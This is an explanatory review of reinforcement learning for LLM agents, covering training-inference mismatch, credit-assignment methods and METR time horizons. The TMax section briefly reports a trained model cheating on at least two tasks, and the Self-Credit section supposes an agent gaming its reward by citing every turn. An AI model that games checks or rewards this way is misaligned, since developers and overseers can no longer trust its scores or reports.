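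*AgentGym-RL* tests interaction length more directly by varying the maximum number of turns within one task, answering questions with a search engine. With a limit of ten turns, agents explored more but often collapsed into repeating useless actions. With a limit of five, training was stable but the reward leveled off. To address both problems, the framework's ScalingInter-RL method starts with a low limit and raises it in stages, so that the agent learns basic skills before attempting long searches. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 38.2% of the test questions correctly, up from 18.8% before training. Xue and colleagues also moved from five turns to ten partway through training. The comparison between the two limits shows that longer interactions are harder to train on. It does not show that the search results caused the collapse, because a ten-turn rollout also contains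 more of the model's own text.

### Training-inference mismatch

One program, the inference engine, samples rollouts, and another, the training engine, computes gradients. Even with identical weights, the two can assign different probabilities to the same token because they add numbers in different orders and round them at different points. This training-inference mismatch makes the data slightly off-policy, as if a different version of the model had generated it.

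*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the update ratio from the mismatch ratio. Suppose the inference engine samples a token with probability 0.50, the training engine gives it 0.48 under the same weights, and an update raises that to 0.54. The update ratio is 0.54 / 0.48, or about 1.13, and the mismatch ratio is 0.48 / 0.50 = 0.96. PPO's usual clipping applies to the update ratio, so controlling the mismatch ratio requires some additional correction.

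*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) used a reference setup in which both engines produce identical probabilities to show that even small differences between them can cause training to collapse with no other fault present. The damage can also come from very few tokens. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, describes sequences in which the sampler gave one token a probability above 0.4 and the trainer gave it about 0.01, while the other tokens differed by about 0.001 on average. The text after such a token is conditioned on a token that is very unlikely under the training engine.

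Li and Liu (2025) divide the harm into bias, which steers the model toward the wrong solution, and variance, which makes the updates so noisy that learning stalls. The mismatch also changes during a run. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that its size depends on the current weights and that smaller updates suppress it. The paper recommends adjusting the learning rate accordingly.

Rare errors are more likely to occur in long rollouts. If one token in 100,000 has a severe mismatch, a 500-token answer has a 0.5% chance of containing at least one, and a rollout in which the model writes 50,000 tokens has a 39% chance. The same arithmetic applies to a very long math solution.

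Tool use could add to the problem through the rare tokens that Xue and colleagues observed. If the two engines' logits for a token with probability P differ by a small amount δ, and their other logits agree, the token's log-probabilities differ by about δ × (1 − P). This is about 0.01δ for a token with a probability of 0.99, and 0.99δ for one with a probability of 0.01. Anything that leads the model to write unlikely tokens should therefore also enlarge the mismatch. Tool use could plausibly do this, but *SimpleTIR* does not measure the mismatch after tool output, so the size of the effect is unknown.

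### The TMax recipe

TMax, the open recipe for terminal agents that Lambert used to illustrate the cost of agentic RL, combines many of these precautions. *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write the training environments from combinations of settings such as subject area, difficulty and type of test. Each environment contains instructions, starting files, a recipe for building an isolated container and a program that checks the result. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, judged 76.4% of the original 14,601 checking programs too weak to enforce a correct solution and found leaked answers in another 10.9% of tasks. Repairs and deletions left 13,565 environments. Lambert's figure of about 14,600 matches the original set. Training on the repaired set raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier set of command-line tasks,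 from 59.8% to 65.6%.

The reward depends only on the outcome of a rollout. Each update uses 32 rollouts for each of eight tasks, and a rollout is limited to 64 tool calls and 65,536 tokens. The program discards groups in which every rollout earned the same reward, and it uses no KL penalty.

For the update, TMax replaces GRPO's clipping with a masking rule called DPPO. The rule compares the sampled token's probability in the training engine with its probability in the inference engine, so it covers both the mismatch between the engines and the effect of updates. *CoTrace* (2026), a later project that uses the same trainer, explains that the program masks a token if the gap between these probabilities exceeds 0.1 and the update would widen it. For example, if the inference engine gave a token 0.50 and the training engine now gives it 0.62, the program masks the token if the rollout succeeded,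 because reinforcing it would widen the gap. If the rollout failed, the token stays in the update because lowering its probability would narrow the gap. A token in a successful rollout that rises from 0.001 to 0.003 also stays in, since the gap is only 0.002. GRPO's clipping would stop reinforcing that token because its probability has tripled.

Another precaution is to reduce the mismatch itself. TMax runs the model's output layer, which converts its internal state into logits, in 32-bit precision (FP32) and the rest of the model in 16-bit. Over the first 100 updates of Qwen 3.5 9B, this greatly reduced the largest differences between the two engines.

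Ivison and colleagues nevertheless found training hard to stabilize, with runs often collapsing after more than 300 steps. They credit three changes with helping: the FP32 layer, groups of 32 rollouts instead of 8, and more reliable containers. They were surprised that reducing noise from the containers could allow smooth training to 1,000 steps instead of a collapse at 300. They do not remove each change separately from the final recipe, so it is unclear how much each one helped. The container problem is more specific to agents than the others, since a program that compares a math answer with a known solution has far fewer ways to wrongly mark a competent attempt as a failure.

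Ivison and colleagues say a typical run takes one to two days, slightly less than Lambert's figure. Lambert's $3,150 for the containers is the team's estimate of what Daytona, a commercial provider, would charge, but the team ran them on its own cluster.

The final scores should be interpreted with care because the paper uses two versions of Terminal-Bench, a set of hard command-line tasks. The team ran all of version 2.0 on Daytona's machines and ran version 2.1 on its own cluster, which could not support one of the 89 tasks.

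| Starting model | Version 2.0, before → after RL | Version 2.1, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 1.5% → 9.4% | 1.9% → 5.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 16.5% → 25.1% | 15.5% → 24.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 21.0% → 33.0% | 20.5% → 29.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 42.7% → 44.9% | 43.6% → 43.9% |

The widely quoted 33% therefore refers to version 2.0. The three smaller models clearly improved, but the largest model's change on version 2.1 is within measurement error. The trained 9B model also cheated on at least two tasks, though it earned no points for doing so. With its precautions, a GRPO-like recipe that rewards only outcomes can train agents on tasks that take dozens of steps.

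### A missing instruction that looked like a lack of ability

CoTrace used TMax's tasks and trainer with the same Qwen 3.5 9B model, but at first the model learned nothing from RL. It never submitted its work, so every rollout scored zero and the updates had no reward signal. A developer could easily have concluded that the tasks were too hard for the model.

The developers first suspected that rollouts were hitting the limit on response length. They raised the limit until the share of rollouts cut off fell from 88% to zero, but the model still submitted nothing. The software was assembling the prompt without telling the model how to submit. Whenever it reset a task, it replaced the environment's formatted instructions with raw task text, and a separate system prompt then overwrote the only other message that mentioned the submission action. Rewards appeared once the developers restored the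 instructions and pointed the container at the right working directory. Later rounds alternated RL with changes to the harness and raised the number of solved tasks from 78 to 90 out of 102. *CoTrace* attributes seven of the twelve extra tasks to RL.

A similar problem occurs in single-response training, where a math model also scores zero if its prompt omits the required answer format. But there the developer can read the whole prompt in one place. An agent's context comes from several programs, and each can drop or overwrite what another has written. Software faults may therefore explain some reported cases of agents failing to learn. A sensible first check is to read complete rollouts exactly as the model received them.

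### Separating tool use from length and model type

A researcher could test whether tool output itself destabilizes training by training one model on rollouts of equal length with and without tool replies. *SimpleTIR* comes closest to this comparison. Training was smooth when the model wrote a single response with an optional block of code, and it collapsed when the model could read the results and continue. But reading the results also meant more turns and more text, so the experiment changed several things at once.

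The evidence on numerical mismatch points at least as strongly to the type of model as to tool use. Without the FP32 layer, Ivison and colleagues saw large spikes in the mismatch when they trained Qwen 3.5 9B, but none when they trained the older Qwen 3 8B on the same kind of terminal tasks. Terminal use alone therefore does not produce the spikes. However, the older model had gone through SFT first and had half the response limit, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the model's design either.

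In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) identify a problem specific to mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of the model they trained contains 256 small networks, called experts, and uses only eight of them for any token. A tiny numerical difference between the inference and training engines can change which eight are used, so training may update different experts from the ones that produced the text. Dense models cannot have this problem because they use all their weights for every token. Yang and colleagues prevented it by recording which experts the inference engine used and using the same ones during training.

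Yang and colleagues also found a source of mismatch that comes from having several turns. Between turns, the harness can convert the model's output to text and back into tokens, which sometimes changes the token boundaries. The trainer then conditions on a sequence that the sampler never produced. Together, keeping the original tokens and replaying the choice of experts reduced the average difference in log-probability from 0.021 to 0.013, in rollouts that could exceed 300 tool calls. They note that the token problem is rare in short tasks, but that discrepancies add up across the roughly 10,000 trained tokens of a long rollout.

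## Assigning credit when one reward covers many steps

When an agent repairing the leap-year function makes the half-right edit and corrects it after a failed test, GRPO reinforces the mistake along with the correction. Each step's proper credit is the change it makes in the chance of success, which can be calculated in this small example. With the probabilities used earlier (0.6 for the half-right edit, 0.5 that the random tests expose it, 0.5 that the agent then fixes it), the chance of success starts at 0.55, falls to 0.25 after the half-right edit, rises to 0.5 after a test fails and reaches 1 after the fix. The edit should therefore get −0.30 and the fix +0.50. The remaining +0.25 comes from luck in which years were tested. Before dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO gives every token about +0.45, the reward of 1 minus the average reward.

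GRPO assigns the wrong credit in this rollout, although its credit is right on average. Only a quarter of the rollouts with the half-right edit succeed, so the advantage at that edit averages 0.25 − 0.55 = −0.30 over many rollouts. But a reliable average takes many rollouts, partly because of the baseline. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) points out that GRPO applies an estimate of the expected reward at the start of the task to every later step, and that this estimate becomes inaccurate over long rollouts with tools.

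### How the noise grows with the number of steps

Write s_t for ∇log π_θ(a_t | h_t), the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the output at step t more likely. With a baseline b equal to the average reward, one rollout of H steps gives the gradient estimate

ĝ = (R − b) · (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_H)

Now assume that the reward depends only weakly on any single step, that the s_t are uncorrelated and that each has about the same variance v. The variance of the product is then roughly the product of the variances:

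Var(ĝ) ≈ Var(R) · Var(s₁ + … + s_H) = Var(R) · H · v

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this argument for agents in *Agentic ESOpt*, following a 2017 analysis of older RL systems. If the rollouts come from the current policy, the s_t are uncorrelated, because each has mean zero given the context before it. The assumption about the reward is less plausible, since some tasks depend on a single decision.

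A toy case shows how this growth increases the number of rollouts needed. Suppose one weight controls how strongly an agent prefers option A to option B at every step, and the agent currently picks each half the time. Only the first choice affects the reward, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. With a baseline of 0.5, the first step contributes exactly 0.25 to every gradient estimate, which is the true gradient. Each later step adds 0.25 or −0.25 at random. In a rollout of 5 steps, this noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, twice the size of the gradient. In a rollout of 101 steps, it is 2.5, ten times the size. Reducing the noise to the size of the gradient requires averaging over 4 of the 5-step rollouts or 100 of the 101-step rollouts.

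This derivation also applies when each step is a single token and there is no tool or environment. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the consequences in single-response reasoning, where an 8-billion-parameter model collapsed after its gradients suddenly grew. The paper compares the sum of the s_t to a random walk that strays further as the response gets longer.

Their remedy replaces the single group average with a separate baseline at each token position. Each baseline is still an average of the group's rewards, but it gives more weight to rollouts that have accumulated larger gradients so far. To measure the gradients with little compute, they take the expression under the square root in Xue and colleagues' formula, which is largest for unlikely tokens, and sum it over the rollout up to that position. With this method, groups of 4 matched the performance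 of groups of 32 and used over 65% fewer tokens, in both single-response and tool-using math. The method only makes the average less noisy and does not look for the decisive step.

Zheng and colleagues go further and stop calculating gradients for individual actions. Their method, a form of evolution strategies, adds a random change to all the model's weights, runs a complete rollout with the changed model and moves the weights toward the changes that earned high rewards. One random change covers the whole rollout, so the gradient estimate contains no sum over steps. They tested the method on Sudoku with a 4-billion-parameter model that fills at most one cell per turn and receives a reward only at the end. With 5 or 10 blank cells, the method was competitive with RL. With 15, its solve rate was 12.5 percentage points higher than that of the better of two GRPO runs.

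The result fits the derivation, but the evaluation set had 32 puzzles, so the 12.5-point difference is four puzzles. More blanks also make success rarer, which weakens the reward signal for any method.

### Groups with nothing to compare

Rare success causes a separate problem for GRPO, because a group produces no update when all its rollouts earn the same reward. If an agent succeeds with probability p, a group of eight contains only failures with probability (1 − p)⁸ and only successes with probability p⁸. At a 2% success rate, about 85% of groups contain only failures. At 50%, 0.8% of groups are all failures or all successes. Larger groups help, but even with the 32 rollouts that TMax uses, 52% of groups would contain only failures at a 2% success rate.

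When only one rollout in a group of eight succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65 and that of each failure is −0.38. The update then depends heavily on that attempt, including any unnecessary steps it took.

The same arithmetic applies to a hard math problem. Long tasks make the problem worse because small errors accumulate and lower the success rate, and because each wasted rollout uses more compute. *From Reasoning to Agentic* cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. A group of eight such attempts that all received the same reward would use about a million tokens and provide no training signal.

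The philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much information RL provides per token in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, and only if the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 2%, it carries about 0.14 bits. Ord assumes more than 10,000 tokens per attempt for the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, based on published figures for DeepSeek-R1, and guesses a million for agentic tasks that take a person an hour or two. RL therefore provides less than one bit per 10,000 to 1,000,000 tokens. He estimates that pretraining provides about 3 bits per token, a figure limited by how predictable the next token already is from the text before it.

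These figures are ceilings on what a model could learn, and Ord lists several reasons to discount them. A model may not absorb all the information in its pretraining text. Scores for partial success could carry more than one bit. A bit about whether a solution worked may also be far more useful than a bit about the wording of a hasty online comment. By his estimate, the largest drop comes before agents appear. Information per token falls by a factor of at least 30,000 from pretraining to long single-response reasoning, then by another factor of 100 from there to his million-token tasks.

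### Comparing actions taken from the same state

A training program could assign credit more finely by pausing at every step, trying several actions and seeing how each turns out, but this would multiply the number of rollouts. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) notes that rollouts of the same task often pass through the same state anyway, for example when several attempts reach the same web page. Its method, GiGPO, finds these repeated states after the rollouts have finished and compares the actions the agent took from each.

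The GiGPO paper illustrates its method with WebShop, a simulated online store. In one rollout, the agent opens the wrong item from a page of search results, goes back, opens the right item and buys it. In another, it clicks to the next page of results and never finds the product. All three clicks started from the same page, so they form a group. GiGPO scores each click by its discounted return, which is the final reward multiplied by γ once for each remaining step. With γ = 0.9 and a final reward of 1, the wrong item gets 0.9³ = 0.73, the right item 0.9 and the next-page click 0. Subtracting the mean of 0.54 gives advantages of about +0.19, +0.36 and −0.54.

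GRPO would give both clicks in the successful rollout the same credit. GiGPO ranks them correctly, although the wrong click still gets a positive score because the agent recovered. This ranking comes entirely from the discount factor, which many agent-training recipes leave out. GiGPO then adds the step-level advantage to GRPO's advantage for the whole rollout.

The extra calculation takes about half a second of a six-minute training iteration. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores with up to 50 steps per task, more than 65% of the states recurred. When no states recur, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that matching states will be harder in complex environments, where they may differ in small ways that do not matter.

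A comparison from one state can also be noisy, because it may rest on only two or three rollouts. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which appeared in September, proposes a method called GACA that varies the balance between the two kinds of credit:

A = (1 − λ) · A_episode + λ · A_step, with λ = min(0.5 + 0.25c, 1)

Here c measures how surprising the agent's response was under its own probabilities, relative to the average response in that rollout. An average response has c = 1 and gets 75% of its credit from the step-level comparison, while a response twice as surprising gets all of its credit from that comparison. The reasoning is that a less predictable response is more likely to mark a real choice between actions with different consequences, and credit for the whole rollout is too coarse for such choices.

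Both methods use Qwen2.5 models. The table gives success rates, with GiGPO in the version that does not divide by the standard deviation:

| Training method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4% | 80.4% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.1% | 90.2% | 67.4% | 75.2% |
| GACA | 96.9% | 98.2% | 81.0% | 83.6% |

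The first three rows come from Feng and colleagues, who trained every method with the same settings and averaged over three runs. The GACA row comes from a different setup, with one trained model per size and the checkpoint that scored highest in validation. When the GACA experiments used only whole-rollout credit, which is essentially GRPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model still reached 85.9% on ALFWorld. More than half of GACA's apparent 24-point lead over GRPO therefore comes from the difference in setup, not from how it assigns credit.

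The controls within that setup are more informative. Step-level credit alone reached 84.6%, and the best fixed mixture reached 93.1%. Shuffling the surprise scores among the steps of each rollout lowered GACA's result from 96.9% to 88.5%, so it matters which steps get which balance. Scores on ALFWorld are already so high that there is little room left to distinguish methods. HGPO, which refines GiGPO's grouping by also comparing the steps that led to a state, had already reached 94.9% and 96.0% with the two model sizes.

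### Using the agent's own summaries

Search agents rarely return to the same state, because each query adds different documents to the context. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, Meta, October 2026) uses compaction, which many long-running agents already perform: when the context fills up, the agent writes a summary and continues from that. Self-Credit has the agent cite, in each summary, the numbers of the turns that supplied important evidence.

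An agent could exploit this by citing everything, so the training program checks the citations against other rollouts of the same question. Two searches match if they retrieve largely the same documents. In a successful rollout, the program multiplies each cited turn's advantage by a factor above 1, unless a failed rollout also cites a matching turn, in which case the factor is 1. The factor is larger if at least two successful rollouts, and no failed ones, cite a matching turn. In a failed rollout, a turn can receive an extra penalty if at least two failed rollouts and no successful ones cite it. Unlike GiGPO's added term, these factors never change the sign of an advantage, so a useful search in a failed rollout is still penalized.

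The main test was BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require an agent to combine facts from several documents in a fixed collection. Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 747 questions and tested them on 83. They also trained Google's small Gemma 4 E4B model on other research questions and tested it on the GAIA and xBench-DeepSearch question sets with live web search.

| Training method | BrowseComp-Plus, 8B | BrowseComp-Plus, 32B | GAIA | xBench-DeepSearch |
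|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.6% | 10.8% | 23.4% | 4.0% |
| GRPO | 27.7% | 33.3% | 34.3% | 11.3% |
| GiGPO | 26.1% | 38.2% | 13.3% | 12.0% |
| SUPO (summaries, equal credit) | 32.1% | 36.9% | 27.2% | 6.3% |
| ECHO (keeps selected turns) | 32.1% | 41.4% | 32.0% | 10.0% |
| Self-Credit | 40.6% | 47.0% | 39.2% | 16.7% |

SUPO is the most useful comparison on BrowseComp-Plus because it also summarizes the context but gives every turn the same advantage. Self-Credit beats it by 8.5 points with the smaller Qwen model and 10.1 with the larger. When the program applied the same rules to randomly chosen turns, the 8B model scored 32.5%, about the same as SUPO, which suggests that the citations identify useful turns. The penalties for repeated failures mattered more than any other part, and without them the 8B model's score fell to 26.5% and it searched excessively without committing to an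 answer. All these results are averages of three runs or single ablations on only 83 questions, so each question accounts for 1.2 points.

The table also shows that GiGPO's success on shopping and household tasks does not transfer reliably. It beats GRPO with the 32B model but scores slightly below it with the 8B model, and Gemma does worse on GAIA after GiGPO training than before.

### Training only at informative turns

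*PivotRL*, a March 2026 paper from Nvidia and UC Berkeley, avoids full rollouts. Its method starts from recorded expert demonstrations of a task. It stops a recording at some turn and has the model sample several next actions, and a checker judges whether each one is acceptable at that point. The method then applies the GRPO update to these single actions.

Most turns are useless for this purpose. On two sets of tasks, in customer service and software engineering, the sampled actions were all acceptable or all unacceptable at 71% of randomly chosen turns. PivotRL therefore tests the turns in advance and keeps only those with mixed results and a fairly low success rate. For an idealized version of the update, the paper proves that the strength of the learning signal is proportional to the standard deviation of the reward. For a pass-or-fail reward with success rate p, the standard deviation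 is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when p is 50% and 0.14 when p is 2%.

The checker matters as much as the selection of turns. It accepts any action that would work, such as a search worded differently from the one in the demonstration, whereas a simpler version required an exact match. On the customer-service tasks, the full method scored 63.8%. Choosing turns at random lowered the score to 59.7%. Requiring exact matches as well lowered it to 57.3%, slightly below SFT on the same demonstrations.

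The experiments used a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any token:

| Benchmark | Before training | SFT | PivotRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 44.4% | 58.4% | 63.8% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 19.1% | 37.4% | 32.7% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 5.4% | 13.8% | 20.0% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 2.5% | 1.5% | 11.3% |

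SFT did better on software repair, the task in the table where a long series of edits has to fit together. PivotRL replaces the final reward with a judgment of the step itself, rather than working out how the step affected the final result. It therefore needs both expert demonstrations and a checker that can identify a good action before its consequences are known.

Nvidia also used PivotRL to train Nemotron-3-Super, a model with 120 billion parameters. Its score on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 12.9% to 61.3% during the stage that included PivotRL. That stage also included other RL environments, and the paper does not separate their effects.

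### Whether agents make credit assignment different in kind

*From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment that first appeared in April 2026 and now covers 69 papers, argues that agents make the problem qualitatively harder. Its best argument is that an agent's intermediate states are hard to replay. To estimate the value of a half-finished math solution, a program can sample several continuations from that point and average their rewards. Doing the same at turn 30 of an agent's rollout requires restoring the files, running processes and websites to their state at that turn. A developer can save and reload an isolated container, but not a live website or a conversation with a person.

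According to the survey, a grader can often check an intermediate line of algebra, but nobody can judge a search query until the results arrive. An agent's actions also differ greatly in importance. Choosing the wrong tool may ruin an attempt, while formatting a message badly may not matter, yet GRPO gives both the same credit.

The survey also describes hidden information as an obstacle, and supports this with a proof that records of what an agent read, did and achieved may not show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent always waits when a server is busy and always proceeds when it is free, and every attempt succeeds. The records cannot show whether waiting helped, because they never contain the opposite choice under the same conditions. But the proof assumes that the agent's actions depend on information missing from the recorded text. A policy in training samples its actions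 from probabilities that depend only on its context, so over many rollouts it will both wait and proceed when the server is busy. The problem is therefore serious for learning from other people's records but much less so for on-policy RL.

The survey first estimates that 100 turns make the signal for each action about 100 times worse relative to the noise than in single-response training. It later says that no universal multiplier follows from the horizon alone, because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the steps vary together. The later statement is easier to defend. The survey's figures also show that more turns don't always mean more tokens. An ALFWorld or WebShop rollout has 5 to 20 turns but only 5,000 to 30,000 tokens, no more than a single response to a hard competition problem. Software tasks, at 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, are longer by either measure.

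Training agents on a plain outcome reward often works, even though it gives every step the same credit. TMax improved its smaller models on terminal tasks with such a reward, and Agent Lightning v1.0, a system for training agents through the software that runs them, also succeeded with one. GRPO, the baseline in the experiments above, raised the 32B model from 10.8% to 33.3% on BrowseComp-Plus and, in Feng and colleagues' experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 4.1% to 72.8% on ALFWorld. According to the derivation, uniform credit makes the estimates noisy, but a developer can reduce the noise by running more rollouts.

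Assigning credit to individual steps has now helped on tasks other than simulated shopping and housework, but the evidence is thin. The strongest comes from Yin and colleagues, with a 32B model that averaged about 39 turns per question. No comparable experiment covers frontier models or tasks with hundreds of turns, and GiGPO's uneven results suggest that a method may lose its advantage in a new environment.

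A finer method might also speed up training without improving the final result. On software repair, *PivotRL* matched the accuracy of RL on complete rollouts with one reward each, using about a quarter as many turns and less than a fifth of the time. The turn count covers only the training samples, not the sampling used to select them or the work of collecting demonstrations.

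## Accumulating errors and limited context in long tasks

Agents rarely finish long tasks, which is one reason training on those tasks yields so little signal. The simplest explanation is that every step adds a chance of failure. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. An agent that is 98% reliable per step finishes 10 steps about 82% of the time and 200 steps less than 2% of the time. In this model, a long task is just a series of short ones, and an agent can improve at it only by doing each step more reliably.

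Setting pⁿ to one half gives the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, n = ln 0.5 / ln p:

| Reliability per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 200 steps | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 1.8% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 13% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 82% | 693 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains on short tasks can hide large gains on long ones. To double the length of task it can finish with 50% success from 64 steps to 128, an agent has to raise its per-step accuracy from 98.9% to 99.5%. The next doubling takes less than another 0.3 points. A benchmark made of single steps would therefore show ever smaller gains while the length of task the agent can finish kept doubling.

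Both of the model's assumptions fail for real agents. Agents can recover from errors, as the one in the leap-year example did when it saw a test fail and fixed its half-right edit. If an agent errs on 2% of its steps but repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.2% of steps do lasting damage, and its success rate over 200 steps rises from under 2% to 67%. On the other hand, a mistake that stays in the context may make the next one more likely, so errors are not necessarily independent.

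### Execution without planning

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they plan badly or because they make mistakes while carrying out a good plan. They built a task that needs no planning and no knowledge beyond what the prompt supplies. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

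The experiment used models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect at the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3 32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. A model with a constant reliability of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models lasted longer, although the smaller ones could already do a single step almost perfectly.

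Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the attempt went on, which a constant error rate cannot explain. To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even when every earlier answer was right, so a long context lowers accuracy by itself. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed nearly perfect for 100 turns when the history had no errors, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. One possible reason is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text plausibly, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

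Self-conditioning cannot explain the early failures in this experiment, because an attempt fails at its first mistake and the context contains no mistakes before then. The effect matters more on tasks that tolerate some errors, where it makes mistakes harder for the agent to repair. Sinha and colleagues report that it is also a significant cause of failure on more realistic benchmarks, including ALFWorld and WebShop, the simulated household and online store from the GiGPO experiments.

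Reasoning training seemed to remove the problem. When Qwen3 models used their thinking mode, which RL had trained them to use, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. RL may have shifted these models from continuing the context toward getting the task right. But the setup also dropped the written reasoning from earlier turns, so the models worked through each turn without referring back to their old answers. Deleting earlier turns also reduced self-conditioning in models without a thinking mode, which supports the second explanation. Telling those models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

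There is still good reason to expect RL to help. An expert's demonstration may contain no mistakes, so a model that learns only from demonstrations gets little practice at recovering from them. In RL, the model makes its own mistakes during rollouts and can earn a reward when it recovers.

Another test measured how many additions a model could do in one turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 managed only a few, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. Among the leading models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Training a model to reason within a single response can therefore greatly extend how long it works without an error. However, addition is unusually predictable work, because no tool result forces a change of plan and the environment never reveals an earlier mistake.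 Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that improvement on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

### METR's time horizons

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the Berkeley research nonprofit METR, gives debugging a complex system as its typical long task, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. It counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. By this standard, a string of additions would not be a long task.

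METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. Its suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays experts to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that for 29% of the tasks METR had to rely on an expert's value instead. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits the curve

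log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β · log₂ t

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are numbers chosen to fit the results. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p is one half, or 2^(α/β). It describes the difficulty of the work and not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions.

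METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since been faster. METR (2026) revised its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89 when it enlarged its task suite in January. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The newsletter post *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours in May 2026, the upper edge of what the suite can measure.

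The time horizon has clearly grown a great deal, but recent estimates of it are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite has few very long tasks, that the human times for those are more often guesses, and that the best models now solve nearly everything in it. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

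Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. In a note on its method's limits, METR (2026) reports that they are similar for math but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating software through a graphical interface, partly because models perceive images poorly. Figures from inside AI companies are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on this work was probably no more than a few hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay, uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do in real work.

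The essay is right that the chart's results do not apply directly to office work. METR says much the same, since its tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program. It also found that agents do worse on messier tasks. But OpenAI's figure for the same range of tasks was 23% in March, so the time horizon on real research is growing too, from a lower starting point.

### Is there a constant failure rate?

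If agents failed at a constant rate per hour of human work, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. OpenAI's figures allow a rough check, because one group of tasks is about twice as long as the other:

| Month in 2026 | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Prediction for 4–8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 5% |
| October | 46% | 35% | 21% |

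The agents did much better on the longer tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data suggests the same for shorter tasks. Their model lets difficulty vary flexibly with the time a task takes a human, instead of assuming METR's straight-line relationship, and it predicted held-out results better. They found that difficulty barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, whereas with a constant failure rate, an agent that completes 90% of 2-minute tasks should complete only about 21% of 30-minute tasks.

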